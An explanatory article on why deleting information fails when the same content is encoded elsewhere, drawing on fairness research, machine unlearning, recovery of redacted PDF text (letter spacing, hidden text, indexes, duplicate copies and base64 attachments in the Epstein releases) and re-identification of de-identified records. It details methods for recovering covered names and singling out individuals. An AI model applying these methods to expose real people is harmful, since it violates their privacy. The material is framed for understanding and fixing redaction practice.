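# Why removing information fails when the same content is encoded redundantly

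## What redundant encoding is and how recovery is measured

Redundant encoding is the presence of the same information in more than one place, so that deleting it from one place leaves it readable in another. Suppose a clinic wants to share its patient forms without revealing anyone's sex. It deletes the "sex" field but keeps the title and first name. A reader who sees "Mrs" and "Margaret" can still tell that the patient is a woman. The patient's sex is the target content, meaning the information that someone wants removed, and the title and first name are redundant encodings of it. "Mrs" is practically an exact copy. A first name is a proxy, a retained variable that predicts the removed one because the two are statistically associated. Guesses based on a first name will sometimes be wrong, as with Robin or Kim. Height and occupation are weaker proxies.

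The same difficulty arises with redacted documents, records stripped of names, the internal representations of machine-learning models, and the text developers use to train those models. The cases differ in where the other encoding is and how hard it is to find.

### Four operations that people call removal

Hiding content leaves it in place but blocks the usual view of it. If the clinic only hides the "sex" column in its spreadsheet, anyone who opens the file can unhide it. Deleting one carrier means erasing only that column. Deleting every carrier means also erasing the title, the first name and anything else that encodes the patient's sex, which requires finding them all first. Inference is prevented when a reader with specified resources can guess a patient's sex no better than from the clinic's overall proportion of women. The clinic might achieve this by deleting fields, coarsening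 values, adding noise or releasing only totals.

Deleting every carrier of a piece of information should prevent it from being inferred, but in practice people list only the carriers they recognise, and the information is still inferred from one they left out.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction for generative AI. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. The paper distinguishes removing training data's influence on a model from suppressing the model's outputs, and notes that a model has no record to delete in the way a database does. In the paper's example, a developer removes every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training set and trains a new model from scratch. The new model may still draw a figure resembling him because it generalises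 beyond the images it was trained on.

### Where the term comes from

The term "redundant encoding" is used in research on discrimination by automated decisions. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) ends with a catalogue of discriminatory practices that includes "discrimination based on redundant encoding", in which a decision-maker who may not test for membership in a protected group uses another test that is equivalent in practice. Dwork and colleagues present this as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", the idea that a system is fair if it ignores attributes such as race and sex. They argue that deleting the fields for sex and "interested in" from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide homosexuality, and cite an informal study that used the stated preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men. They also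 give the older example of redlining, in which lenders refuse services to neighbourhoods because of who lives there, using address as a substitute for race.

Redundant encoding can occur without anyone intending it. Dwork and colleagues warn that attributes may have encodings that the user, the advertising network and the advertiser are all unaware of.

A few years later, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used the term "redundant encodings" more loosely in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, to mean any ways of predicting protected attributes from other features. They give these encodings as the reason "fairness through unawareness" does not work, crediting a 2008 paper by Pedreshi and colleagues. Their own remedy uses the protected attribute to adjust a predictor until its error rates are equal across groups, so whoever applies it has to keep the attribute.

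The looser definition matters because many weak proxies add up. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of browsing history. A visit to one website is correlated with being female far too slightly to classify anybody, but a whole history of such visits can classify people fairly well. If two groups are the same size and a feature follows a bell curve in both, with the averages a tenth of a standard deviation apart, that feature alone identifies the group correctly 52% of the time. With a hundred such features, independent within each group, accuracy rises to 69%. With a thousand, it reaches 94%, and deleting any one of them barely changes it.

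The chapter makes an exception for small sets of features hand-picked to be roughly independent, where a sensitive attribute may have no good redundant encoding. For larger feature sets, its conclusion that unawareness is ineffective has held up. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) still describes leaving out protected attributes as generally insufficient, because other features can encode them.

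### Measuring what is left

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable S whose values have probabilities p, it is H(S) = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. The mutual information I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X) is how much seeing X reduces uncertainty about S on average. When S is the target content and X is everything that remains, I(S;X) is the residual information.

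Suppose a secret bit S is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There are three copies of S, each correct with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent.

| Copies kept | Information about S | Accuracy of the best guess |
|---|---|---|
| three | 0.86 bits | 97.2% |
| two | 0.74 bits | 90% |
| one | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| none | 0 bits | 50% |

Deleting one of three copies removes only about 14% of the information, because the other two also hold most of what it held. Going from two copies to one removes another 0.21 bits but doesn't change accuracy. Two copies agree 82% of the time, and the reader is then right in nearly 99% of cases. In the remaining 18% they conflict and the reader has to guess at random, so overall accuracy is 90%, the same as with a single copy. With two copies, though, the reader also knows which guesses are reliable, and accuracy doesn't measure that.

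Engineers build this kind of redundancy on purpose. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* uses the same three copies as a first example of an error-correcting code. A sender transmits each bit three times over a channel that flips 10% of them, the receiver takes a majority vote, and the error rate falls to about 3%. Reaching the one in 10¹⁵ error rate required for a saleable disk drive takes about sixty repetitions. Someone trying to remove content stored in many correlated places faces a similar code, but one that nobody designed or documented.

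Synergistic information is the opposite case because it exists only in the combination of fields. For example, let A and B be two independent fair bits and let S = A xor B, so that S is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Each field alone carries 0 bits about S, but the pair carries the full 1 bit. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats this as the canonical example of synergistic information. *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (2025) compares it with two identical copies of a bit, where all of the information is common to both fields.

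Two natural ways of auditing a dataset each miss one of these cases. Examining each field by itself finds the copies but misses both halves of the xor pair. Deleting each field in turn and looking for a drop in recovery finds the xor pair, since losing either half makes the content unrecoverable, but misses two exact copies, since losing either changes nothing. Real data can contain both patterns at once, so a test has to cover the retained fields jointly.

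Accuracy also needs a baseline. *Classification* gives the example of a classifier that predicts no fatal traffic accident for anyone, which is almost always right but useless for assessing risk. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) measures recovery as a gain, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the best possible adversary's accuracy to the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. One noisy copy of the fair bit gives a gain of log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85. If 95% of people share an attribute, an attack with 95% accuracy has a gain of zero.

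The gain is also limited, because it can miss information about rare attributes. Suppose 1% of patients have a condition, and a retained field raises the probability to 40% for a few patients. The best single guess for each of them is still "no", so the gain is zero. Mutual information would be positive, because the field has revealed a great deal about those patients.

### Who is trying, and what they already know

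Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, show how far that can be from practice with the example of intercepted encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt them, and yet an ordinary reader learns nothing. The authors therefore measure information relative to a set of permitted prediction methods, V, which they name a predictive family. The uncertainty H_V(S|X) is the lowest average log-loss, −log f[x](s), that any method f in V achieves when it predicts S from X. Usable information is the improvement over predicting without X:

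I_V(X→S) = H_V(S|∅) − H_V(S|X)

If V contains every possible method, this equals mutual information. For removal, V is the adversary class, meaning the set of recovery methods that the removal is claimed to withstand. In the xor pair, whether S can be recovered depends on V. A logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, trained on both A and B predicts 50% for every record, because neither field has any linear relation to S, but a four-row lookup table recovers S perfectly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can hold much total information but little usable information.

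Processing data can increase its usable information, as decryption does, even though it cannot increase ordinary mutual information. A release that is safe against simple readers may therefore become unsafe after someone transforms it.

Claims that information has been removed also transfer badly from one class of adversary to another. Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, then attacked them with other families. On three datasets common in fairness research, the representations mostly hid the attribute from the family used in training but leaked it to the others. A similar difference separates two goals in concept erasure, which means changing a representation or a model so that a chosen concept can no longer be read from it or produced by it. Linear guardedness stops only linear predictors from recovering the concept.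 *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the representation and the concept, which stops every predictor.

Auxiliary information is what the adversary knows from outside the released material. For the clinic's forms it is the common knowledge that Margaret is usually a woman's name. In the xor case, publishing A reveals nothing about S to most people and everything to someone who already holds B; cryptographers use exactly this arrangement as the one-time pad, with B as the key. Proving that A is independent of S does not protect S from the holder of B. Stadler and colleagues build this into their measure by comparing an adversary who has the release and the side information with one who has the side information alone. (They also prove that useful representations must leak something, a matter for the section on guarantees.)

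The target content also needs to be stated exactly, because a rule that protects one group can leave a smaller group inside it unprotected. Dwork and colleagues imagine an advertiser who must show an advertisement to HIV-positive people at the same rate as everyone else. The advertiser can follow this rule and still aim at people with AIDS by showing them the advertisement and withholding it from other HIV-positive people.

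### Probes, relearning tests and failed attacks

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal representation. The tester runs many inputs through the model, records the internal vectors it computes, trains the probe to predict the property from those vectors, and scores it on examples not used in training. A score above the baseline shows that the property can be read from the vectors, but not that the model uses it.

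Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed how a failed probe can mislead. They trained a network to classify tweets as positive or negative and tried to keep information about the author's race out of its representation, using the tweet's dialect as a proxy for race. During training, a second network, the adversary, tried to predict race from the representation, while the first learned to make it fail. The data were balanced, so chance was 50%. The adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, which looks like complete removal. The researchers then froze the representation and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Larger adversaries, more heavily weighted ones and groups of adversaries reduced the leak but did not eliminate it.

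The two networks nominally belong to the same adversary class, so the 49.0% cannot mean that the class was unable to recover the information. Training had probably adapted the representation to defeat one particular adversary as that adversary changed, while a new adversary had the easier task of training against a fixed representation. The leak is small, at least 0.03 bits per tweet for an accuracy of 59.7%, but an attacker can combine several tweets by the same author. If the attacker's errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets would be right about 98% of the time. Errors on one person's tweets are surely correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but the leakage per tweet still understates what a collection of tweets reveals.

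A relearning test, unlike a probe, changes the model. The tester trains the model briefly and checks whether the removed content returns faster than it would be learned from scratch. This requires a control, ideally a model that never saw the content and gets the same further training. If the tested model recovers the content much sooner than the control learns it, some of the content had survived in a form that the tested model's outputs did not show. Without the control, the tester cannot distinguish recovery from ordinary learning, especially if the further training material contains the answers.

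A successful recovery shows that the content is still present, provided that the attacker did not get the answer from auxiliary information or the base rate. A failed recovery is weaker evidence that the content is gone, because the attacker may have had too little data, stopped training too early, looked at fields one at a time or used the wrong class of method. Failure is stronger evidence when the class is narrow and the attacker searched it thoroughly. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from N samples, which typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N when the predictive family is simple enough. A tester with plenty of data can therefore say with some confidence that no linear classifier recovers the content to any useful degree. A nonlinear classifier might still recover it, as might an attacker who holds the other half of an XOR.

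## Redacted documents: letter spacing, hidden text and other copies

Redaction means removing or covering passages of a document before releasing it. Most redactors now work on PDFs, which record the position of every character on a page. Drawing a black rectangle over a name adds an object to the page but may leave the name in the file as ordinary text. Even if the software deletes the name, the spacing of the letters around the gap can narrow down what it was, and the name may also appear in an index, an attachment or another copy of the document.

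### Text left under black boxes

Some software draws a box over the text but leaves the text in the file, so anyone can select the covered line, copy it and paste it into another program. In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023) tested all 11 redaction tools they found in the first five pages of Google results for three search phrases. Two, PDFzorro and PDFescape Online, left the full text in place, though their developers have since fixed the fault.

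The researchers also searched about ten million US court documents for text that was covered by a box but still present in the file. They found 6,541 covered names in 710 documents and roughly 140,000 covered words in total, sometimes whole paragraphs. They sent the list to the US courts, which notified the people affected.

This failure is so familiar that people sometimes report it where it hasn't happened. In December 2025, as a new law required, the US Justice Department began publishing its records on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019. Reports soon spread that readers could recover the redacted text by copying and pasting. Wyatt (2025), in *A case study in PDF forensics*, examined a random sample of the first seven datasets for the PDF Association, an industry body, and found the redactions sound. The department had turned the pages into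 images and blackened the pixels, so there was no text under the boxes.

Wyatt checked a few reports of copy-and-paste failures and traced them to exhibits from two lawsuits, which the department had released earlier and separately. Those exhibits had text under their boxes that could be copied, but they lacked the page numbers beginning with "EFTA" that appear on every page of the new release. The sample was small, and the seven datasets came to 9,659 pages out of an eventual total of more than three million, so Wyatt's result doesn't cover most of what the department published.

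### How a PDF records letter spacing

A PDF places text with an instruction that contains a string of characters and, where needed, small corrections to their positions, called shifts. Each character has an advance width, set by the font, that determines where the next character starts by default. A shift moves a character away from that default position. Shifts are measured in units of a thousandth of the font size, so one unit in 12-point type is 0.0042 mm, far too small to see.

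Most redaction tools that delete the chosen characters leave a gap of the same width so that the rest of the line doesn't move. The width of the gap is then a redundant encoding of the deleted text, though an imperfect one, because different words can be equally wide. Bland and colleagues give "martian", "templar" and "mineral" as examples in Times New Roman. Each contains one m (1,593 units in the font file), one r (683), two letters from the group a, c, e and z (909 each), two from the group i, j, l and t (569 each), and either an n or a p (1,024), for a total of 6,256. Anyone who measures the gap can rule out "cat", which is only 2,387 units wide. Digits nearly always have the same width, so the gap left by a redacted phone number reveals little beyond the number's length.

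Microsoft Word adds another trace. It lays out text using its own internal letter widths, which differ slightly from those in the font it embeds in the PDF. When saving a document as a PDF, Word keeps a running total of these differences from left to right along each line. Once the total exceeds three thousandths of the font size in either direction, Word adds a correcting shift to the letter it has reached and resets the total to zero.

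Suppose, with invented figures, that each letter after a name adds 1 unit to the total, and that Word makes a correction by shifting the letter that takes the total past 3. If the name leaves the total at 0, the shift falls on the fourth letter after it, but if the name leaves the total at 2, the shift falls on the second. Deleting only the name leaves the shift where it was, so a reader who finds it on the second letter can rule out every name that would have put it on the fourth. In real documents, the name also affects shifts after the first one, because the loop Word uses to calculate its internal widths never resets its remainder.

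The positions of the unredacted letters therefore still contain information about the deleted ones. This information can also distinguish some words of equal width. Bland and colleagues spent several months working out Word's spacing rules from its output and code, and found one scheme in Word 2007 to 2016 and another from Word 2019 onwards.

Whether these traces survive depends on the redaction tool. Bland and colleagues found that all 11 left something:

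| What remained after redaction | Tools |
|---|---|
| The full text | PDFescape Online; PDFzorro in its ordinary mode |
| Exact width, plus shifts in the neighbouring text | PDFelement; Qoppa PDF Studio; Foxit PDF Pro; Nitro PDF; Adobe Acrobat with the save postponed |
| Width, without the shifts | OpenText Brava; iText pdfSweep |
| Approximate width, in an image of the page | Rapid Redact; redactpdf.com; Adobe Acrobat in normal use; PDFzorro in its "lock" mode |

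OpenText Brava also revealed the number of letters, because it replaced each deleted character with a space.

### Testing names against the gap

A name can't be read directly from its width, so an attacker needs a list of candidates. Bland and colleagues' program, Edact-Ray, tests them one at a time. It works out what the PDF would have looked like with each candidate in the gap, and eliminates the candidate if the resulting width or shifts differ from those in the real file. An ordinary laptop tests 80,000 candidates a second, so a list of 151,671 American surnames takes about two seconds.

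The method automates what Claire Whelan and David Naccache did by hand in 2004, when they fitted images of printed letters into the space left by a redacted country name in an Iraq War memo. Measuring by eye becomes unreliable with long lists of candidates, and it misses shifts smaller than a pixel.

To measure how much the spacing reveals, Bland and colleagues simulated redactions in New York Times articles. They chose places where a surname occurred, substituted each surname on their list, redacted it and recorded the spacing that remained. The leaked information is the mutual information between the name and the redacted file. Because the same name in the same place always produces the same file, this equals the entropy of the recorded spacings, averaged over places. For example, if four equally likely names produced two distinguishable spacings, with two names each, the redacted file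 would leak 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the name.

Some surnames are much more common than others, so the researchers weighted each surname by its frequency in the voter rolls of North Carolina, Ohio and Washington. With this weighting, an attacker who hasn't seen the document has 13.1 bits of uncertainty about a surname. The table shows how many of those bits a document in 10-point type leaks, and how often the most common surname that fits the gap is correct.

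| Font | No shifts, as in a Google Docs export | Word 2007–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Courier | 2.7 bits | 2.7 bits |
| Times New Roman | 7.8 bits, 28% correct | 10.8 bits, 59% correct |
| Arial | 7.9 bits, 28% correct | 10.7 bits, 58% correct |
| Calibri | 11.4 bits, 66% correct | 12.2 bits, 81% correct |

Every character in Courier has the same width, so the gap reveals only the number of letters. Calibri, Word's default font for many years from 2007, has more varied character widths than Times or Arial and leaks the most. (The paper's conclusion gives the success rate for Calibri as 14%, which contradicts its results table and the discussion of it.) Word 2019 leaks slightly less, with success rates of 53% in Times and 79% in Calibri.

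In the Times example, 2.3 bits of uncertainty remain, equivalent to about five equally likely surnames. The attacker guesses correctly more than one time in five because one of the remaining names is usually much more common than the others. If all 151,671 surnames were equally likely, the same file would leak more information (12.4 bits), but the attacker would start with 17.2 bits of uncertainty and guess correctly only 11% of the time. The number of bits leaked is therefore a poor guide to the danger unless one also knows the initial uncertainty.

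Redacted text is easiest to recover when it comes from a short list of possibilities. A redacted country name set in Times in Word 2007–2016 leaks 5.8 of its 5.9 bits of information, and 99% of guesses are correct. A first name and surname together are harder to recover, with 20% of guesses correct in Times and 38% in Calibri.

### What happened with real documents

These figures come from simulations in which the true name was always on the list. Bland and colleagues then tested documents that US agencies had released under the Freedom of Information Act, along with reports by inspectors general, who investigate misconduct in government agencies. They kept only redactions that clearly covered names, came first on their line and had spacing that exactly matched one of the Word schemes, which left 769 out of about 58,000. Later redactions on a line are harder to attack because the running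 total also depends on the earlier ones.

No candidate fitted 421 of the 769 redactions. The other 348 are the "hundreds" that the paper describes as broken, but only three of them were narrowed to a single name. The typical result was a shortlist, with a median of 494 candidates in the Freedom of Information documents, drawn from a list of about seven million forms of names.

A shortlist can also be wrong. To estimate how often, Bland and colleagues looked at the names they could read under boxes in court documents, and found that only 28% had a form their list covered. About 72% of searches should therefore have returned no names, but only 55% did, so in roughly 17% of cases the program probably returned only wrong names. For this reason, they say that their method rules names out and does not discover them.

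The researchers could check the method properly on the court names because the answers were available. They deleted each name that was on their list and ran the program, and the true name was among the candidates every time. In two of these cases, the name was the only redaction on its line. The program returned 24 candidates for one and 210 for the other. According to the 2022 preprint of *Story Beyond the Eye*, the true names were only the 14th and 127th most common, so guessing the most common name would have failed both times.

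The risk is much greater when an attacker can shorten the list of candidates. Thirteen bits are enough to pick out one person from about 8,000 if the spacing divides the candidates evenly, and someone investigating a leak inside a company may have a much shorter staff list. The researchers' best results on real documents came from nine redacted nationalities in a national security archive. Using a list of 509 possibilities, they found a single match for five of the nine.

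### What turning the page into an image fixes

Converting a page to an image, or rasterising it, removes any live text and blurs Word's tiny shifts, but the gap can still be measured. Bland and colleagues tested 235,560 names in each of ten places in court documents. In the original PDF, the names produced 2,017 different widths on average. Rasterising at 600 dots per inch reduced this to 377, and at 300 dots per inch to 252. On average, about 930 names share each width at the lower resolution, compared with about 120 in the original.

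That is a substantial improvement, but a careful attacker might still recover some of the lost precision from the image, because software usually draws the edges of letters in shades of grey that depend on the letters' exact position. Bland and colleagues left this for future work.

The order of redaction and scanning also matters. Many organisations scan a document and then apply optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads the image and adds a layer of searchable text. If they redact after that, the text layer contains spacing that an attacker can use. If they redact before scanning, the layer contains only what was visible on the redacted page.

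### Indexes, bookmarks and earlier revisions

In October 2020, a US court released a redacted deposition by Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of Epstein. The transcript included an alphabetical index of the pages on which each word appeared. The redactors blacked out sensitive words in the index but left the surrounding entries and the page numbers, so even perfect redaction of the main text would not have protected the names.

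Journalists at Slate used these to work out many of the names. As Above the Law's *problems with redactions ghislaine maxwell edition* (2020) recounts, one blacked-out entry came between "airport" and "alcohol", so its first letter had to be "a" and its second "i", "j", "k" or "l". Another blacked-out entry further down the alphabet listed the same pages, where the two words appeared side by side, so they were probably a first name and a surname. The journalists then used the context of the testimony to identify the person. They solved another entry because the same word appeared in a lawyer's street address, which was left unredacted.

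An index is a rearranged copy of the words in a document. Each clue in this one was weak, but an entry's alphabetical position, its page numbers and some public knowledge of the case were together enough to identify a person. Schneier (2020), in *Reverse-Engineering the Redactions in the Ghislaine Maxwell Deposition*, first thought the technique was new, then added that scholars had used a similar one in 1991 to recover the Dead Sea Scrolls. According to Lowering the Bar's *Another Lesson About Redaction*, redacting an indexed document may require redacting much of the index too. Deleting the sensitive entries with their page numbers and closing the gaps would also have removed the alphabetical clue.

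Parts of a PDF that don't appear on the page can also repeat its content. Bland and colleagues mention that the bookmarks in the European Union's contract with the vaccine maker AstraZeneca revealed funding information that the redactors had covered in the text.

A PDF may also contain its own earlier versions. Software can save a change by adding it to the end of the file and leaving the rest intact, which is called an incremental update. Ordinary PDF readers show only the latest version, but forensic software can extract the earlier ones. If a redactor deletes a name and saves the file this way, the unredacted page is still in the file.

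Wyatt found two such updates in the first file of the Epstein release, both harmless. One changed the PDF version number and the other added page numbers. The file also contained a block of metadata that ordinary PDF software cannot detect, with the date of processing and the names of the programs the department had used. This revealed nothing about the case either, but it had survived a process designed to remove metadata. The department took more care with photographs, converting JPEG images to plain bitmaps, probably because JPEG files often contain the camera's serial number and the place where the picture was taken.

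### The same passage in another copy

Large collections of documents contain the same text many times. Email replies usually quote the messages before them, and several people may have kept copies of the same report.

In *Powerful people, random redactions*, Fowler and Diaz (2026) reviewed the Epstein files for the US broadcaster NPR and found many duplicates, some with different redactions. One Justice Department slide presentation appeared six times, with different information blocked out in each version. A reader can compare such copies and recover anything visible in at least one of them.

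Even careful reviewers will miss a name in some copies. Suppose they miss a particular name in 2% of the copies they check, and that their mistakes are independent. With six copies, the chance that at least one still shows the name is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. Real mistakes are not fully independent, since some names are harder to spot than others, but each additional copy still gives reviewers another chance to miss the name.

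This also makes error rates per page look more reassuring than they should. The department told NPR that it had found unredacted information identifying victims on 0.1% of the released pages. Fowler and Diaz pointed out that this would still be more than 3,000 pages. A single page can reveal a name that is redacted everywhere else. The German broadcaster DW found a transcript in which the redactors had covered a witness's name everywhere except on the last page, where a lawyer thanked her by name.

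The Department of Justice instructed reviewers to judge the relevance of each document independently of the others. Reviewers could tag duplicates, such as individual messages from an email chain that someone had already reviewed as a whole. The release still contained many copies with conflicting redactions, so the tagging can't have caught them all.

The department also had difficulty knowing what to search for. According to Michigan Public (2026), the department told federal judges in a February 2026 letter that victims and their lawyers had identified "new identifiers (such as nicknames, email addresses, and family names)", which it was adding to its searches. A search for someone's full name finds every exact copy of it but misses a nickname in one email and a relative's surname in another.

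In November 2026 the US Congress's House Oversight Committee criticised the department for "deficient redactions" that had exposed victims' sensitive information. Associated Press' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026) reported that a lawyer for some of the victims had counted thousands of missing redactions, which exposed the names of nearly 100 women. The committee also described claims that other redactions had gone too far and concealed the names of alleged accomplices. Covering more text overall would not have solved the problem, because the redactors covered too little text in some places and the wrong text in others.

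Correcting a file after its release creates another copy to compare. The Miami Herald noted that a court had released the same documents from the Maxwell litigation several times, sometimes with subtle differences. One later version of a Maxwell deposition contained new redactions, including two of the word "children". Anyone who had kept an earlier version could use the new black marks to find the newly covered text and read it there. Replacing a faulty file on an official website therefore protects people only from readers who haven't already downloaded it.

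### Attachments printed as code

The Epstein files also contained copies of email attachments as encoded text, which did not look like documents. Email was designed for plain text, so mail programs convert attachments into text before sending them, usually with an encoding named base64. The encoding divides a file into groups of six bits and represents each group with one of 64 characters. The name Margaret, for example, becomes TWFyZ2FyZXQ=. The recipient's program normally turns the code back into a file, but *So much went wrong with the Epstein File release* explains that how the email prints depends on the program and its settings. Some of the released emails included page after page of raw code.

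This code is an exact copy of the attachment, but searching it for a name finds nothing, and a human reviewer sees only gibberish. Security Magazine's *Epstein File Data Security Update* (2026) reported in February that Mahmoud Al-Qudsi, a software developer, had come across such code by accident. In a post for his company, NeoSmart Technologies, he described an attachment that ran to 76 pages of characters. Parts of the email itself had been redacted, but not the pages of code.

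Decoding the text takes one command, but the pages were images, so someone first had to read every character correctly. OCR software performed badly because it is designed to produce sensible words, and base64 contains none. In *recovering hidden pdf attachments from epstein document release*, grahamg reached 98.5% accuracy with a commercial service, which is excellent for prose but too low to rebuild a file. If the errors were random, only about a third of the 76-character lines would be free of them.

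NeoSmart Technologies' *EFTA00400459 has been cracked, DBC12.pdf liberated* describes how Al-Qudsi solved this. He typed out some lines by hand and used them to train a small neural network to recognise the characters. It learned to recognise nearly all of them but kept confusing the digit 1 with the letter l, which differed by three pixels at most, because the hand-typed examples contained a few mistakes. Al-Qudsi found the mistakes using a second copy of the email elsewhere in the release, in which the two characters differed in other ways. Once he corrected them, the attachment opened. Its contents were unremarkable, but other people then used similar methods to decode more attachments from the release.

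The second copy contained the same code and was hardly any clearer, but it was useful because its errors were different, as with the three noisy copies in an error-correcting code. Comparing the two copies exposed mistakes that couldn't be detected from either one alone.

Courier's equal character widths hid deleted names better than any other font in Bland and colleagues' tests, but here they made recovery easier, because Al-Qudsi could cut each page into a regular grid of characters. He could not reuse the method on attachments printed in fonts with variable widths.

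### What the repairs cost

The safest repair for an ordinary document is to replace the name before making the PDF. The US National Security Agency recommends this for Word files, and Bland and colleagues consider it probably the only perfectly secure method. If the author substitutes "REDACTED" for every name, Word calculates all the spacing from that word, and the original name leaves no trace on the line. But the text moves, so lines may break in new places and references to line or page numbers may no longer match. The method also requires the original file, which a court archive or newspaper often doesn't have, and some legal rules forbid changing anything outside the redacted passage. Redacted documents are released partly so that readers can trust that the rest is authentic.

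Someone who has only the PDF can remove the shifts and round the width of each gap up to a fixed size. This leaves uneven spaces between words, but the gap no longer identifies a name as precisely. Edact-Ray can also convert the whole document to a monospaced font, which reduces the leak to 5 bits or less but changes the appearance of every page. Readers could still work out the number of letters unless the tool also rounded the gaps. Wyatt notes that readers of the Epstein files can count the letters behind a redaction in Courier by comparing it with the lines above and below.

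Redacting the whole line preserves the page's appearance but removes words that readers were entitled to see. It also gives less protection than the width of the box suggests if the extra words are easy to guess. Covering "Mr" and "said" along with a surname, for example, adds little uncertainty. Bland and colleagues expect large language models to make such guesses easier.

Page images prevent copying and pasting and hide most of the fine spacing, but they make a document harder to use. In the files Wyatt examined, the department had reduced photographs to 96 dots per inch and 256 colours, which made text on objects in the pictures hard to read. The searchable text it added with OCR was often wrong, so a search can miss a passage that is visible on the page. None of the files had the structural tags that accessibility standards require, so blind readers using screen readers had to rely on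 the same faulty text.

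## Records with the names removed

An organisation that shares records about people usually deletes the names, addresses and phone numbers first. The remaining fields can still identify someone if another list contains the same facts next to a name.

In the 1990s, the agency that bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees gave researchers the records of about 135,000 employees and family members, and sold a copy to industry. The records had no names but included nearly a hundred fields for each medical visit, among them the patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science, paid twenty dollars for the voter list of the city of Cambridge, which had the same three fields along with names and addresses. Governor William Weld lived in Cambridge, and Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, reports that six people on the list had his birth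 date. Only three of those were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his ZIP code, so the three fields were enough to identify his medical records.

Birth date, sex and ZIP code together form a quasi-identifier, a combination of fields that can single someone out even though no one field does. The combination redundantly encodes the name, which can be decoded using the voter list as auxiliary information.

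### How three fields single someone out

In a ZIP code with 25,000 residents, about 12,500 are the same sex as the person an attacker is looking for. If ages are spread evenly over 78 years, about 160 of those have the same birth year, and an average of only 0.44 have the same birth date. There are 2 × 78 × 365 = 56,940 combinations of sex and birth date, so the chance that nobody else in the ZIP code matches is (1 − 1/56,940)^24,999, or about 64%. The mathematician John D. Cook has a version of this calculation on his website.

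Because birthdays coincide by chance, more than a third of the residents share their combination with someone else, even though there are over twice as many combinations as people. Counting bits can hide this overlap. John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* puts the three fields at 29.7 bits, slightly more than the roughly 28 needed to give every American a different number, and calls it plausible that they could identify everyone.

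Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that the three fields were probably unique for 87% of Americans. That figure, which people still quote, is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, found 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle couldn't fully explain the difference, but suspected it came partly from the 1990 data, which gave ages by ZIP code only in five-year bands.

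Golle used 2000 census counts of people by sex, age and ZIP code, and assumed that births were spread evenly over the year. In a group of n people with the same sex, birth year and ZIP code, the expected fraction whose birthday is unique within the group is (364/365)^(n−1). This is 76% in a group of 100 but 6% in a group of 1,000, so students in university towns are much harder to single out than older people. The table shows how the national result changes with less precise fields.

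| Known besides sex | Unique within ZIP code | Unique within county |
|---|---|---|
| Full birth date | 63.3% | 14.8% |
| Month and year of birth | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Year of birth | 0.2% | 0.0% |

To identify a person from a unique record, an attacker also needs a list that includes the person's name. Sweeney's team later tried the method on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had put health and genetic information online. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), 579 of the 1,130 profiles included all three fields, and the team named 241 of those people, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right if nicknames counted as matches.

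### Making people share a description

Sweeney's fix, k-anonymity, requires every combination of quasi-identifier values in a release to occur at least k times. The data holder can replace birth dates with years, remove the last digits of ZIP codes or leave out unusual records. An attacker who knows someone's birth date, sex and ZIP code then finds at least k records that fit.

That hides which record belongs to a person, but it may not hide what the record contains. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, give the example of a fictitious hospital that publishes a table with k = 4:

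| ZIP code | Age | Conditions of the four patients |
|---|---|---|
| 130** | under 30 | heart disease (2), viral infection (2) |
| 1485* | 40 or over | viral infection (2), cancer, heart disease |
| 130** | 30–39 | cancer (4) |

Alice sees an ambulance take away her neighbour Bob, who is 31 and lives in ZIP code 13053. She can't tell which of the four records in the last row is his, but all four patients have cancer, so she learns his diagnosis anyway.

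This can happen by chance in large releases. Machanavajjhala and colleagues consider 60,000 records in groups of five, with three equally likely conditions that are unrelated to the other fields. The chance that the other four people in a group have the same condition as the first is (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would therefore reveal the condition of everyone in them, a total of 740 people.

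Their own proposal, ℓ-diversity, also requires a good mix of sensitive values within each group. The mix needed depends on what the attacker knows. In their example, Alice has a 21-year-old Japanese friend in the first group, where half the patients have heart disease and half have a viral infection. Alice knows that heart disease is very rare among Japanese people, so she concludes that her friend almost certainly has the infection.

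### The case that the risk is overstated

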